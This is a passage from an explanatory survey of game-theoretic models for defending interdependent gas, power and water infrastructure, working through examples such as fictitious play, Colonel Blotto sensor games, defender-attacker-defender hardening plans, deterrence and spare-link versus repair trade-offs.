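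In a large network they estimate those chances by simulation. They start a failure at one site, let it pass along each link with a fixed probability, and average the damage over 10,000 runs. Any of the cascade models in the previous section could supply the chances instead. Once every site has its full value, the defender can solve the game as if the sites were independent, which is much faster than considering every combination of defences.

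The shortcut works only if protecting a site stops direct attacks on it but has no effect on failures that spread from its neighbours. Letchford and Vorobeychik compare this to airlines that screen their own passengers' bags carefully but rarely check bags transferred from another carrier. The assumption is reasonable for a guard or a firewall. It fails for a backup cooling tank at the substation, which would not stop an intruder but would bring the value of the pumps back down from 9 towards 4.

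They also prove that ignoring dependence can multiply the loss by a factor that grows with the number of sites. For example, ten treatment plants, worth 1 each, might all rely on a control centre that is worth nothing by itself. A defender who looks only at intrinsic worth never guards the control centre, so the attacker strikes it and causes a loss of 10. Always guarding the control centre would limit the loss to 1.

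An accurate map is harder to get. One of their test networks, a map of the internet's routing, has 6,474 sites and 13,233 links, so there are about 21 million pairs of sites. If one in every thousand pairs that look unconnected actually had a link, the map would be missing about 21,000 links, more than it shows. Their remedy is to slightly reduce the chance of spread along each known link and give every other pair a small chance of spread. This keeps the defender from trusting the map completely, but it doesn't identify the missing links.

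### The gas-power-water game

In the two-site game, the values were given. *Game Theory for Secure Critical Interdependent Gas-Power-Water Infrastructure* (Ferdowsi, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) calculates such values from the physics of gas, power and water networks, using a state-space model like the one for the water tower in the previous section.

The simulated system has four generators, two water tanks and two gas stores. Each generator has two states, its rotor angle and rotor speed, and each tank and gas store has one, its pressure. That makes 12 states, eight of them electrical, and one matrix equation describes how each changes over time given the others. The dependencies between networks are entries in the matrix. Lower gas pressure reduces the mechanical power going into the gas-fired generators, and lower water pressure reduces the output of all the generators. Gas compressors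 and water treatment plants in turn draw power from the grid.

The attacker chooses up to five of the 12 states and disturbs them at the same time. The equation then gives every state's drift from its normal value. The payoff is the extra cost of generating power, calculated by multiplying each electrical state's drift by that state's effect on the cost and adding up the results until the defender detects the attack. Because the payoff includes only the electrical states, an attack that cut off a town's water without affecting the generators would count as no loss. In this game, defending the other networks matters only as a way to protect the grid.

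The defender runs detection filters in six subsystems, two for each network. Each filter compares readings with the model's predictions, which requires data from the subsystems it is connected to. Communication capacity limits how often they can exchange data. If a subsystem gets *m* connections during a period of *T* seconds, an attack on it stays hidden for T/m seconds. Going from 100 connections to 200 halves that time, while going from 300 to 400 cuts it by only a quarter. The defender must divide a fixed number of connections among the six subsystems.

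The game is far too large to solve by hand. There are 1,585 ways to choose one to five of the 12 states. The allocations in the published solution all come in blocks of 100 connections, and 12 such blocks can be divided among six subsystems in 462 ways if each gets at least one. Ferdowsi and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that approaches the equilibrium step by step.

### Solving a game by fictitious play

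George Brown introduced the algorithm, fictitious play, in 1951. Two simulated players play the game repeatedly, and in each round each player picks its best reply to the frequencies of its opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in a zero-sum game the players' long-run frequencies converge to an equilibrium.

In the two-site game with the cooling water, the guard and the attacker both start at the substation. On the second night the attacker moves to the pumps, because the guard has never been there. After three nights at the substation, the guard sees that two of the three strikes have hit the pumps and moves there for seven nights. By then the attacker has returned to the substation, and the two keep switching sites. The table gives the nights on which the guard's record swings furthest from equilibrium, and the loss if the defender stopped the algorithm there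 and used the record as its odds of guarding each site.

| Nights played | Share of nights at the substation | Loss against the attacker's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 7.00 |
| 22 | 68% | 6.14 |
| 37 | 41% | 5.95 |
| 60 | 63% | 5.70 |
| 86 | 44% | 5.58 |
| Equilibrium | 53% | 4.74 |

The swings shrink, but after 86 nights the defence can still be 18% worse than the equilibrium. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error in fictitious play falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth would take about 100 times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten choices per player in which the error falls only as one over the cube root, so the same cut takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily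 Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that there is no limit to how slow the convergence can get. In one of their games, with 76 choices per player, the same cut would take 100 million times as many rounds.

Those games are special constructions, and there is no reason to think the infrastructure game resembles them. Robinson's theorem doesn't provide a stopping rule, but an engineer can check the error at any point by calculating the attacker's best reply to the defender's record and the defender's best reply to the attacker's. The gap between the two resulting losses is the most by which the answer can be off. A game with a few hundred rows and under two thousand columns is also small enough to solve exactly by linear programming.

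### How much the equilibrium gains

The obvious alternative is to give every subsystem the same number of connections. Ferdowsi and colleagues found that, against an attacker who plays the equilibrium mixed strategy, equal allocation raises the expected extra cost 35% above the equilibrium. (The equilibrium cost is therefore 26% lower than the cost of equal allocation, not 35% lower as the abstract states.) An attacker who chooses the best reply to equal allocation raises the cost a further 18%, to 59% above the equilibrium. The 59% figure is the fairer comparison because the equilibrium cost already allows for the attacker's best reply.

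Protecting the grid alone also does badly. When the defender puts all its connections into the electrical subsystems, the expected extra cost rises by about 30%, because the attacker, which only wants to harm the grid, can do so through the gas and water networks. When 1,200 connections are available, the attacker randomizes between two sets of five targets, both of which include the two gas stores. The set it uses 87% of the time also includes a water tank, so most of its targets lie outside the grid.

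At this equilibrium, the defender uses one allocation 98.2% of the time, giving two subsystems 300 connections each, two 200 and two 100. If the defender always used that allocation and the attacker knew it, the expected harm could rise by at most 1.9%, because attacks on the other allocations, used 1.8% of the time, can't do less than zero harm. Nearly all of the gain over equal allocation comes from giving more capacity to the subsystems that matter more. An operator could get that gain with a fixed plan, which would be much easier to run than a random one.

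Extra capacity also helps in the simulation, where 40% more connections reduce the expected extra cost by 36%. Exposure times would shorten by only 29%, so the rest of the reduction is probably because a disturbance takes time to build up and early detection stops it before the worst part.

These percentages come from one invented system whose physical parameters Ferdowsi and colleagues chose to make it stable. Equal allocation is also a weak baseline. Few control engineers would monitor a minor tank as closely as a main generator, so the gain over what a competent operator already does is likely to be smaller than 59%. How much smaller depends on whether the operator already takes the gas stores into account.

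### Sensors as battlefields

Randomising matters much more when protection either works completely or fails completely. In *Colonel Blotto Game for Secure State Estimation in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure*, Ferdowsi, Saad and Mandayam (2017) study an attacker who breaks into sensors and sends false readings. Their example has 10 generators, 11 gas pipelines and 11 water pipelines, with 32 clusters of sensors reporting to a central server.

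The server runs a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts each quantity from the last estimate and a physical model, then corrects the prediction using the new readings. If the readings stray too far from the prediction, an alarm sounds. An attacker who controls a cluster therefore wants to push the estimates as far from the true values as possible without setting off the alarm.

A cluster's value is then the largest estimation error that one burst of false readings from it can cause without the readings looking more unusual than a fixed limit allows. The error is a sum of squares over the states of all three networks, each weighted by its importance. Because the filter uses the joint model, a false reading from a gas pipeline can shift the estimate of a generator's output, and the cluster's value includes that error, just as the pumps' value of 9 included half the substation's value.

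The two sides then divide their budgets among the clusters, and whoever commits more to a cluster wins its whole value. This is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders split their troops among battlefields. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review of the field by Paarporn and Marden (2026), Émile Borel described the game in 1921, and the only general solution covered two battlefields for more than half a century after a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force. Brian Roberson solved the case of three or more equal battlefields in 2006.

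A fixed allocation is easy to beat if the attacker knows it. If a defender with 100 units of budget puts one unit on each of 100 equally valuable clusters, an attacker with 20 units can spend slightly more than one unit on each of 19 clusters and capture 19% of the total value. In general, if the attacker's budget *Ra* is smaller than the defender's budget *Rd*, a defender whose known allocation is proportional to value loses about Ra/Rd of the total. Paarporn and Marden give the same share for a defender who publicly commits its whole budget, and report that dividing the budget in proportion to value is the best way to commit it.

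If the defender instead draws the amount for each cluster uniformly at random between zero and two units, it still spends one unit per cluster on average. An attacker wins a cluster a quarter of the time if it spends half a unit there, and half the time if it spends one unit. Each unit therefore wins half a cluster on average, however the attacker divides its budget, as long as it spends no more than two units on any cluster. Its 20 units capture an average of ten clusters, or 10% of the total.

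When the clusters differ in value, the defender scales each range to match. If a cluster holds a share *φ* of the total value, the defender draws its protection evenly between 0 and 2φRd. An attacker who spends *r* there wins the share φ with probability r/(2φRd), so its expected gain is

φ × r/(2φRd) = r/(2Rd)

The cluster's value cancels out. Adding up the attacker's whole budget gives an expected loss of Ra/(2Rd).

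The defender can't improve on this, because the attacker has a strategy against which no other division of the defender's units does better. In the example, the attacker leaves each cluster alone with probability 80% and otherwise spends a random amount between zero and two units on it. One unit of defense on a cluster then halves the attacker's chance of success there, from 20% to 10%.

Randomising therefore halves the loss, from Ra/Rd to Ra/(2Rd), which accounts for the reported improvement of at least 50% in cluster protection. The abstract claims this improvement over "any non-strategic action", but the simulation compares the equilibrium only with a fixed allocation proportional to value, against an attacker who knows that allocation. Interdependence helps determine how much each cluster is worth, and so how to scale the random draws, but the factor of two would be the same for sensors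 in 32 unrelated factories.

Ferdowsi and colleagues also simulated 50 rounds with a budget ratio of 0.2. The attacker compromised 11% of the clusters on average, compared with a predicted 10%. Since both simulated players drew their allocations from the formulas, the simulation checks the arithmetic but doesn't test how a real attacker would behave.

In the 100-cluster example, the defender's draws add up to 100 only on average, and on a typical day the total is off by about six units. Game theorists call the version with this looser budget the General Lotto game, and they use it because exact Blotto solutions are hard to find. Paarporn and Marden consider it an accurate approximation when there are about ten or more battlefields. Where the two versions differ, the weaker side does better in the Lotto version, so the formula underestimates how well a defender with the larger budget would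 do in Blotto.

A defender that could put more than the attacker's whole budget on every cluster would lose nothing. With 32 clusters, this would take more than 32 times the attacker's budget. Below that level, no pair of fixed allocations is an equilibrium. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) similarly finds that a game about where to place intrusion detection may have no equilibrium in fixed choices.

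### Protecting only the gas network

Suppose a gas company persuades the administrator to protect only the gas sensors, which account for 38% of the total value. Ferdowsi and colleagues found that, with an attacker's budget a quarter of the defender's, the average error in the estimate of one gas pipeline's state rose from 0.18 to 0.47. The gas sensors had more protection than before, but the attacker went in through the power and water sensors.

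The apparent close agreement of the formula's predicted 2.86-fold rise in total error depends on an odd rule about ties. In the formula, neither side spends anything on the unprotected clusters, and the rule splits the clusters' value equally. A real attacker would spend a token amount and take all of that value. It would then gain the unprotected 62% plus about 5% from the gas sensors, compared with 12.5% when the defender covers everything. By the model's own logic, protecting gas alone should therefore multiply the total error by more than five.

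Despite this result, a gas company may not always need to pay to protect its neighbours' sensors. False water readings can corrupt the gas estimates because the filter uses both water and gas readings. The company could instead filter only its own readings, which would prevent this but make its estimates less accurate. The game doesn't give the defender this option.

A wrong estimate also doesn't always interrupt service. An operator may believe a false pressure reading and open the wrong valve, or may notice that the reading makes no sense and call a crew. The game ends before the operator responds, so its losses are in units of estimation error, which a defender can't compare directly with the cost of a blackout.

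### When one breach is enough

All the games so far add up losses site by site. This suits the Minnesota attacks, where each town's problems stayed local, but not Colonial Pipeline, where an attack on the office network stopped the whole line. Paarporn and Marden's review describes the opposite extreme, a weakest-link objective, under which the defender succeeds only if it holds every site. The attacker then has a best-shot objective and needs to win only one site.

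A defender of *n* sites does exactly as well as it would in an ordinary Lotto game if the attacker's budget were *n* times as large. If the defender's budget, Rd, is at least *n* times the attacker's budget, Ra, the chance of a breach is nRa/(2Rd). If it is smaller, the chance of holding every site is Rd/(2nRa). In the table, the defender has five times the attacker's budget.

| Number of sites | Share of value kept when losses add up | Chance of no breach at all |
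|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 25% |
| 32 | 90% | 8% |

A defender that would lose a tenth of its sensors in the additive game almost never keeps all 32. It would need 160 times the attacker's budget to cut the chance of a breach to 10%. An operator that keeps adding remote connections therefore has to increase its security spending in proportion to keep the risk of a breach the same.

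The best strategies also change. The attacker spends its whole budget on one site, chosen at random, because a second breach gains it nothing. The defender picks a random amount and spends that amount on every site, because any site with less would become the target.

This makes the Lotto game's assumption that the budget only has to hold on average matter much more. The highs and lows largely cancel when the defender draws 100 separate amounts, but its total spending swings between zero and twice the budget when it draws one amount for all the sites. A company might manage something like this with inspections, by running a surprise sweep of every site in some weeks and none in others. It can't vary firewalls or staff this way, so the formula probably overstates how well a defender that relies on them can do.

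Most infrastructure lies between the two extremes. Three water mains may run to the same hospital, each through several pumping stations. The defender must hold every station on at least one main, so the attacker must break at least one station on every main. Paarporn and Marden describe how researchers use the weakest-link result to build solutions to such path games. These games resemble real networks more closely, though they still treat each station as either held or lost.

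*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) extends the weakest-link game to a defender with several kinds of protection. The "sites" are now types of attack, such as phishing and ransomware, and each kind of protection may work against several of them to different degrees. The paper solves the game exactly for two types of attack. For more than two, it gives upper and lower limits on the defender's success, which appear to coincide based on numerical tests.

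Suppose a defender has four units of each of two tools, and the attacker spends one unit on phishing and three on breaking into remote connections. If each tool works against only one type of attack, the formula gives the defender a 50% chance of stopping both. If each tool works equally well against both types, the defender can shift effort towards the bigger threat, and the chance rises to 53%. The gain is small here because the defender must still stop both attacks.

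### One administrator for three networks

Both 2017 games have a single defender for gas, power and water. In the gas-power-water game, Ferdowsi and colleagues treat the three owners as one administrator, reasoning that the owners work together to control their infrastructure. In the sensor game, the owners send all their readings to an administrator who also has the complete model of the three networks.

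In most places no such administrator exists. The administrator would have to know the entries in the joint matrix, including how much output each generator loses when water pressure falls. A power company may know this about its own plants but has little reason to tell the water company, and still less to publish it. The administrator would also need authority to move money and capacity between companies. In the two-site game, the guard's extra nights at the pumps mostly protect electricity customers, so a water company that counted only its own loss of 4 would see no reason to pay for them. Separate owners play a different game, with several defenders.

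Pooling the data would also create a new target, the central server, which receives every reading and runs the filter for all three networks. In the sensor game, the attacker can break into any of the 32 clusters but not the server, although an attacker who reached the server would not need to win any battlefields.

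## Which components should be hardened if the attacker will see the result?

An attacker can find out where fixed defences such as blast walls, buried cables and locked control cabinets are, whereas guards can change posts and keep them secret. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) report that public sources often contain everything an attacker needs to plan a devastating attack. Their planning model therefore assumes that the attacker has seen the defences and knows the network as well as its operator does.

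### Harden, attack, reroute

The model has three moves. The defender chooses components to harden, meaning to make proof against attack, within a budget. The attacker sees the choice and disables as many of the other components as its resources allow. The operator then runs what is left as well as it can, which usually means rerouting flows. Researchers call this a defender-attacker-defender model, since the operator is on the defender's side. In symbols, the problem is

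min over w, max over x, min over y of c·y

Here *w* lists the components to harden, *x* the components to attack, and *y* the operator's flows. The costs *c* include a penalty for every customer left without service. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last "min" finds the cheapest way to run any given damaged network. The "max" finds the attack that makes this lowest cost as high as possible. The first "min" finds the hardening plan whose worst attack does the least harm.

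Suppose a city needs 100 MW of electricity, and its homes also burn gas for heating, which counts as another 20 units. A north power line can bring in 60 MW and a south line 55 MW. A local gas-fired power station can produce 50 MW. A compressor station pumps gas to the homes and the power station, and it runs on some of that gas, so a blackout doesn't stop it. The attacker can destroy any two of the four components.

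| Components destroyed | Electricity lost | Gas lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor and north line | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Compressor and south line | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Both lines | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| North line and power station | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| South line and power station | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Compressor and power station | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A defender who can harden one component should choose the compressor. The worst remaining attack then cuts both power lines and causes a loss of 50, compared with 60 if the defender hardens the north line instead. A defender who can harden two should choose the power lines and leave the compressor exposed, which limits the loss to 20. Hardening the compressor and the north line would leave a loss of 40.

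The best pair of components to harden may not include the best single one. Brown and colleagues therefore object to ranked lists of assets, which planners fund from the top until the money runs out. They give the example of a town with one bomb-disposal truck, which belongs in the centre. If the town has two trucks, the best places for them may both be elsewhere.

The defender can treat the 50 as an upper limit only if the attacker is limited to two components. An attacker who doesn't know that the power station runs on the compressor's gas may pick a less harmful pair, but can't pick a more harmful one.

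### Finding the best plan one attack at a time

Checking every combination is easy with four components. With 100 components and enough money to harden five, there are about 75 million plans, and finding the worst attack against each is itself a large search.

Brown and colleagues first merge the attacker's problem with the operator's. They keep destroyed components in the model but add a penalty for using them that is larger than the penalty for leaving customers unserved, so the operator never uses them. When the operator's problem is a linear programme, as with DC power flow, its lowest cost equals the highest value of a related problem called the dual. Replacing the operator's problem with its dual turns "maximise the minimum" into a single maximisation, which standard software can solve.

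Duality usually can't simplify the hardening decision, because the attacker's choices are yes or no and such problems have no equivalent dual. In *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011) instead use decomposition, which alternates between two smaller problems. The first finds the hardening plan that does best against a list of known attacks, and the second finds the worst attack on that plan, which is added to the list.

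The table traces this for the city when it can harden one component. The list starts with the worst attack on the unprotected system, which hits the compressor and the north line.

| Round | Best plan against the list | Worst loss from attacks on the list | Attacker's best reply | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harden the compressor | 0 | Both lines | 50 |
| 2 | Harden the north line | 20 | Compressor and south line | 60 |
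| 3 | Harden the compressor | 50 | Both lines | 50 |

In round 1, hardening the compressor looks perfect because the only listed attack would then destroy just the north line, which the city can do without. Once the attack on both lines is added, hardening the north line looks better because it disrupts both attacks and leaves only the loss of gas. But the attacker's reply to that plan does more damage than the reply to hardening the compressor. In round 3, every plan allows a loss of at least 50 from one of the three listed attacks. Adding more attacks cannot lower that minimum, and hardening the compressor limits the loss to 50, so the search ends.

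*Best Response Intersection* proves a limit on how many times an algorithm of this general kind has to solve the attacker's problem. If the defender can protect *k* targets and the attacker can strike *z*, the limit is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *k* + *z*. For five protected targets and three strikes, that is 56 regardless of the network's size, though each problem gets harder as the network grows. A plan that protects none of the targets in a known attack can't beat the best plan found so far, because the attacker could repeat that attack in full. This rules out most plans without any calculation.

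The operator at the bottom level can also be many people acting separately. Alderson and colleagues apply the model to a city built partly on islands, where an attacker destroys bridges and drivers then choose their own routes through the traffic.

### Plans for coupled networks

*A mathematical framework to optimize resilience of interdependent critical infrastructure systems* (Ouyang, 2017) applies the three-move model to connected power and water systems. The attacker picks a location, and everything inside a certain area fails, whichever network it belongs to. This accounts for geographic interdependence, which models of supply between networks leave out. If the north line in the example ran past the compressor's fence, a single strike could cause a loss of 65, although the loss from either component alone is at most 20. The defender can protect weak components or build new ones, and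 a decomposition algorithm finds the exact optimum. *Game-Theoretic Decision Making for the Resilience of Interdependent Infrastructures Exposed to Disruptions* uses the three-move model on a power and gas system.

*Attack-defense game modeling framework from a vulnerability perspective to protect critical infrastructure*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues, keeps the defender's first move but replaces the operator with a simulated cascade on a standard 57-node test grid. Each line trips when its load exceeds a fixed multiple of its normal level. The defender and attacker have equal budgets, which they divide in turn among the five nodes whose loss does the most damage. The chance that an attack on a node succeeds is the attacker's share of the total spending there.

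Cascading failures can make losing a smaller node more damaging than losing a larger one. Node 14 handles 2.9% of the grid's power and node 15 handles 8.0%, but when lines can carry 1.5 times their normal load, losing node 14 does about a fifth more damage. A defender who ranked nodes by size would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

The advice on spare capacity is less reliable. The defender's payoff rises to 0.299 when lines can carry 1.6 times their normal load, falls to 0.181 at 1.7, and returns to 0.300 at 1.8. Wu and colleagues recommend 1.6. But in their solution for 1.9, the defender spends nothing on node 1 while the attacker spends 44.5% of its budget there. By their formula, the attacker could be certain of taking an undefended node with a tiny amount, and moving the rest to node 8 would raise its chance of success there from 9% to 58%. The attacker is almost certainly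 not making its best reply, so the search method, a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, probably stopped before reaching an equilibrium. Some of the jumps between 1.6 and 1.8 may be similar errors.

The same team (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) then coupled a power network to a gas network in *Attack-defense game of interdependent infrastructure systems considering cascading failures*, and found that narrowing the gap in importance between nodes makes the system more resilient. This makes sense when the attacker can choose the target. If two nodes are worth 9 and 1, an attacker with one strike can destroy 9, but only 5 if the operator can rearrange supply so that each node is worth 5.

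Clavijo Mesa, Wu and Zio (2025), in *Game theory-based defense strategies against coordinated attacks on multi-state interdependent critical infrastructures*, model a power network connected to a water network. Each pumping source can draw on two power nodes and each generator on two water nodes, so a failure spreads from one network to the other only when both suppliers fail. Protecting the three most connected water nodes cut the attacker's payoff by two-thirds, from 0.2263 to 0.0756. Protecting three power nodes made little difference, raising the defender's payoff from 0.977 to 0.984.

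Two things weaken the conclusion that water should come first. First, an attack on an unprotected node always succeeds in this model, so the two-thirds figure compares protection with no protection, not a good plan with a mediocre one. Second, the water network has the layout of a well-known test case for the New England power grid. One of its nodes lies on nearly half of all the shortest routes, and losing it cuts combined service by 15%, compared with 1% for the most damaging power node to lose. Real water systems may not have such a node, depending on how their pipes are laid out. Alderson and colleagues had already criticized studies that use abstract networks in place of the models engineers rely on, writing that these stand-ins "might be useful, but we do not know".

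### Backup power for base stations

Hardening can also mean giving a component its own supply. In *Interdependence-Aware Game-Theoretic Framework for Secure Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Ferdowsi, Eldosouky and Saad (2020) study a city where mobile base stations send instructions to self-driving cars. The attacker can't reach the cars or the stations, so it reduces the stations' power supply while trying to avoid detection. If it cuts a share *x* of the power on a line, the defender notices with probability *x*. The attacker's expected gain is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), which is highest when it cuts half the power.

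The defender gives its limited backup power to the stations whose failure would disturb traffic most. In simulations, this reduced the disturbance by up to 40% compared with giving every station the same amount.

The defender moves first in this model, but that often makes no difference. An attacker who worries about detection on the lines or at the generators cuts half the power whatever backup it sees. Only an attacker who worries about detection at the base stations responds to the defence. It cuts another half a watt at a station for each extra watt of backup there, which cancels half the benefit. The model counts backup in watts with no time limit, but most base stations in the Iberian blackout had only batteries, which could run down.

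### A plant small enough to check by hand

*Stackelberg-Leontief Model for Optimal Defense of Industrial Sites* (Aviso, Lamberte and colleagues, 2023) combines a defender who moves first with an input-output table, the basis of inoperability models. The modeled plant has a boiler, a combined heat and power unit, a chiller and a reverse-osmosis unit that purifies water. The units supply one another, and the table converts each unit's lost capacity into lost sales and saved purchases. The attacker strikes the two units whose lost output is worth most.

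The reverse-osmosis unit produces water worth $12,330 an hour, and an attack removes 20% of its capacity, a loss of $2,466 an hour. An attack on the heat and power unit removes 30% of an electricity output worth $1,449 an hour, a loss of $435. The attacker chooses these two units because their losses are the largest. Protecting the reverse-osmosis unit costs $100 an hour and halves its lost capacity. The attacker still strikes the same two units, but the plant's profit under attack rises 26%, from $3,823 to $4,828 an hour.

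Aviso and colleagues suggest that leaving some units unprotected may be a good way to divert an attacker. In their example, however, leaving the heat and power unit exposed pays because the unit loses money. It consumes fuel and treated water worth $8,834 an hour to produce heat and electricity worth $2,355, so an attacker who disables part of it saves the owner money. The published prices imply that the plant earns only $4,089 an hour when nobody attacks it, which is less than the defended plant earns under attack.

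The listed attack also stays the same whatever the defence, although it should change. When the defender protects the heat and power unit, attacking it is worth only $145, so the attacker would do better to strike the chiller for $240. This happens in three of the 11 affordable plans. Correcting it wouldn't change the best plan, but a model of an attacker who sees the defence should account for the switch in target.

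### When it pays to be seen

In the city with the two power lines, the defender would reduce the average loss from 50 to about 27 if it could protect a component chosen at random each night, using the best probabilities, and hide the choice from the attacker. Visible hardening is worse here because the attacker always strikes, so seeing the defence only helps it choose a target.

The problem changes if the attacker may choose not to attack. In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, Wu and Amin (2018) compare a defender whose security effort is visible to the attacker with one whose effort is hidden. Attacking a facility and securing one are both costly. Effort is the probability that a facility is secure when the attacker arrives, so even an attacker who can see the effort doesn't know whether a particular facility will be secure.

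Their example has three roads. The average traveller's cost is 17 normally, and 20, 19 or 18 if an attacker closes road A, B or C, so the damage is 3, 2 or 1. Suppose an attack costs 1.5. Road C is then not worth attacking. To make the attacker indifferent about a road, the defender needs an effort of

(damage − cost of attack) ÷ damage

which comes to 50% for road A and 25% for road B. If the attacker can see these efforts, it has nothing to gain and stays away, and a tiny bit more effort would settle the matter. Deterrence therefore costs the defender 75% of the price of fully securing one road. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price.

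| Price of fully securing one road | Defender's total cost if effort is hidden | Defender's total cost if effort is visible | Attacker's response to visible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.75 | Stays away |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.50 | Stays away |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Closes road A |

At a price of 1, the defender makes the same effort whether or not the attacker can see it. If the effort is hidden, the attacker doesn't know that the roads are well protected and attacks five times in six. At a price of 2, a defender whose effort is hidden would protect road A a third of the time and road B never. Deterrence requires more effort on both roads but still costs less overall, because no attack follows. At a price of 5, deterrence would cost 3.75, more than the damage of 3 from leaving road A open, so the defender does nothing and gains nothing by moving first. With these numbers, the defender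 stops benefiting from visible protection once the price passes 4.

In the patrol game, publishing the odds made no difference because the attacker's gain was exactly the defender's loss. Here the attacker also pays for its attack, and the defender gets none of that money, so both sides can be better off if there is no attack.

Deterrence depends on a good estimate of what an attack costs. If the defender assumes 1.5 but the true cost is 1, the attacker expects to gain 0.5 from either road and always strikes. With security priced at 2, the defender then pays 1.5 for it and loses another 1.5 in damage, which is as bad as having no defence. Many of the July 2026 attacks on water systems used a simple method, which suggests that exposed controllers cost little to attack.

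Ismail, Leneutre and colleagues (2016), in *A Methodology to Apply a Game Theoretic Model of Security Risks Interdependencies*, found a similar but smaller benefit for the communication equipment that controls a power grid. They used data on the Polish transmission system, which has 420 generators and 3,504 lines, and assumed ten regional control centres and one central office that manages the computers for all of them. Their measure of damage includes the overloads that follow when an intruder trips lines or stops generators.

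The defender protects the central office most heavily because its time server, login server and update system reach every control centre. When the defender moves first, it puts slightly more effort into each machine, and the attacker cuts its effort roughly in half. On the time server, for example, the defender's effort rises from 0.972 to 0.986 and the attacker's falls from 0.287 to 0.146. The defender's total cost falls by about 7%, and the attacker's payoff falls by two-thirds.

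Ismail and colleagues also changed some of the inputs by 10% in either direction over 10,000 runs, and the recommended defence moved by about 2% at most. This test covers errors in the estimates of risk and of how machines affect one another, but not errors in the assumed layout of the control centres. The layout matters more to the conclusion that the central office should be defended first.

### Worst attacks and likely attacks

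One objection to the three-move model is that it prepares for the most damaging attack, which may never come. The attackers the FBI described in July 2026 looked for controllers on the open internet. If an operator had spent its money protecting the two substations whose loss would do the most damage, it would still have lost its pumps. The usual alternative is to score each scenario by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do, and then spend on the scenarios with the highest scores. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this approach.

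Alderson and colleagues reply that the probability of an attack isn't a fixed input, because attackers respond to defences, as in the example of the ten towns. They add that protecting components in ranked order until the budget runs out is unlikely to give the best plan, even if every score is right. The city's compressor also illustrates this point.

The reply is convincing about which target an attacker will choose but weaker about what the attacker can do. Suppose the city can harden two components. Under the worst-case plan, it hardens both lines and loses 20, whether the attacker can strike one component or two. If it hardens the compressor and the north line instead, it loses nothing to a single strike and 40 to a double one. The worst-case plan is better on average only if more than half of the attackers can strike two components at once. Hardening a line has little effect on how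 many teams an enemy can send, so a planner can reasonably assign probabilities to the number of teams while still assuming that each attacker picks its best target.

Brown and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of solving the model for several levels of attacker strength and applying common sense to the results. If the city can harden only one component, the compressor is the best choice against an attacker who can strike one or two components. Against an attacker who can strike three, the north line is best, because hardening it limits the loss to 60, compared with 100 if the compressor is hardened. When the best choice changes like this, the operator needs better information about the attacker before spending the money.

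A model does not account for failures that the modeller left out of the network, however strong the assumed attacker is. Alderson, who works at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), told the NPS Foundation that hardening is not enough because surprising failures keep occurring.

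## Is it better to build spare links or to repair quickly?

Besides hardening, a defender that expects some attacks to succeed can spend money on spare links or quick repair. Spare links make a network more robust because service can continue by another route. Keeping crews and parts ready makes it more resilient because outages end sooner. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure* (Chen, Touati and Zhu, 2019) puts both options into one game, in which the attacker sees the network and knows how long a repair would take before deciding whether to strike.

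### Build, attack, repair

The network has *n* nodes, such as substations or radio masts. The defender first chooses which pairs of nodes to link. The attacker then removes some of the links. After a delay, the defender may build new links or rebuild the lost ones. Every link costs the defender the same amount, and every removal costs the attacker the same amount.

The game runs for one unit of time, say a year. The network works as long as every node can reach every other node by some path. Otherwise it counts as down. The payoffs are

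defender's payoff = share of the year the network works − cost per link × links built (before and after the attack)

attacker's payoff = share of the year the network is down − cost per removal × links removed

A link cost of 0.02 is equivalent to the defender losing 2% of a year's service, or about a week. Both sides' moves have costs, so the game isn't zero-sum. As with Wu and Amin's roads, the defender may be able to make an attack cost more than the attacker gains from it.

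### The fewest links that survive an attack

Joining ten nodes takes at least nine links. Mathematicians call such a minimal network a tree, and removing any one of its links splits it. To survive the loss of any *k* links, every node needs at least k + 1, because the attacker could otherwise cut off a node by removing all the links it has. Each link has two ends, so the network needs at least

n(k + 1)/2

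links, rounded up to a whole number. A Harary network, named after the mathematician Frank Harary, achieves this minimum. For ten nodes, a ring of ten links survives any one removal. Linking each node to the one opposite adds five links, and the resulting network of 15 survives any two. If each node instead has links to the nodes one and two places away on either side, the network has 20 links and survives any three.

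Each step up requires only one more removal from the attacker, but the defender must add five more links, because the defender has to strengthen every node while the attacker can pick just one. In a network of 100 nodes, the defender would need 50 more links for each step.

### Working backwards

Suppose a network has ten nodes, and a link costs 0.02 to build and 0.05 to remove. The attack comes 0.3 of the way through the year, and repair takes another 0.13 of a year, or about seven weeks. Chen and colleagues solve the game backward from its last stage, which gives a subgame perfect equilibrium.

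After the repair, 0.57 of the year would remain. Even if the attacker had removed every link, nine new ones would cost only 0.18, so the defender will always repair. The attacker can therefore cause an outage of at most 0.13 of the year. Removing two links costs the attacker 0.10, which is less than it gains from the outage, but removing three costs 0.15, which is more. It will therefore attack every network that it can split by removing two links, and no others.

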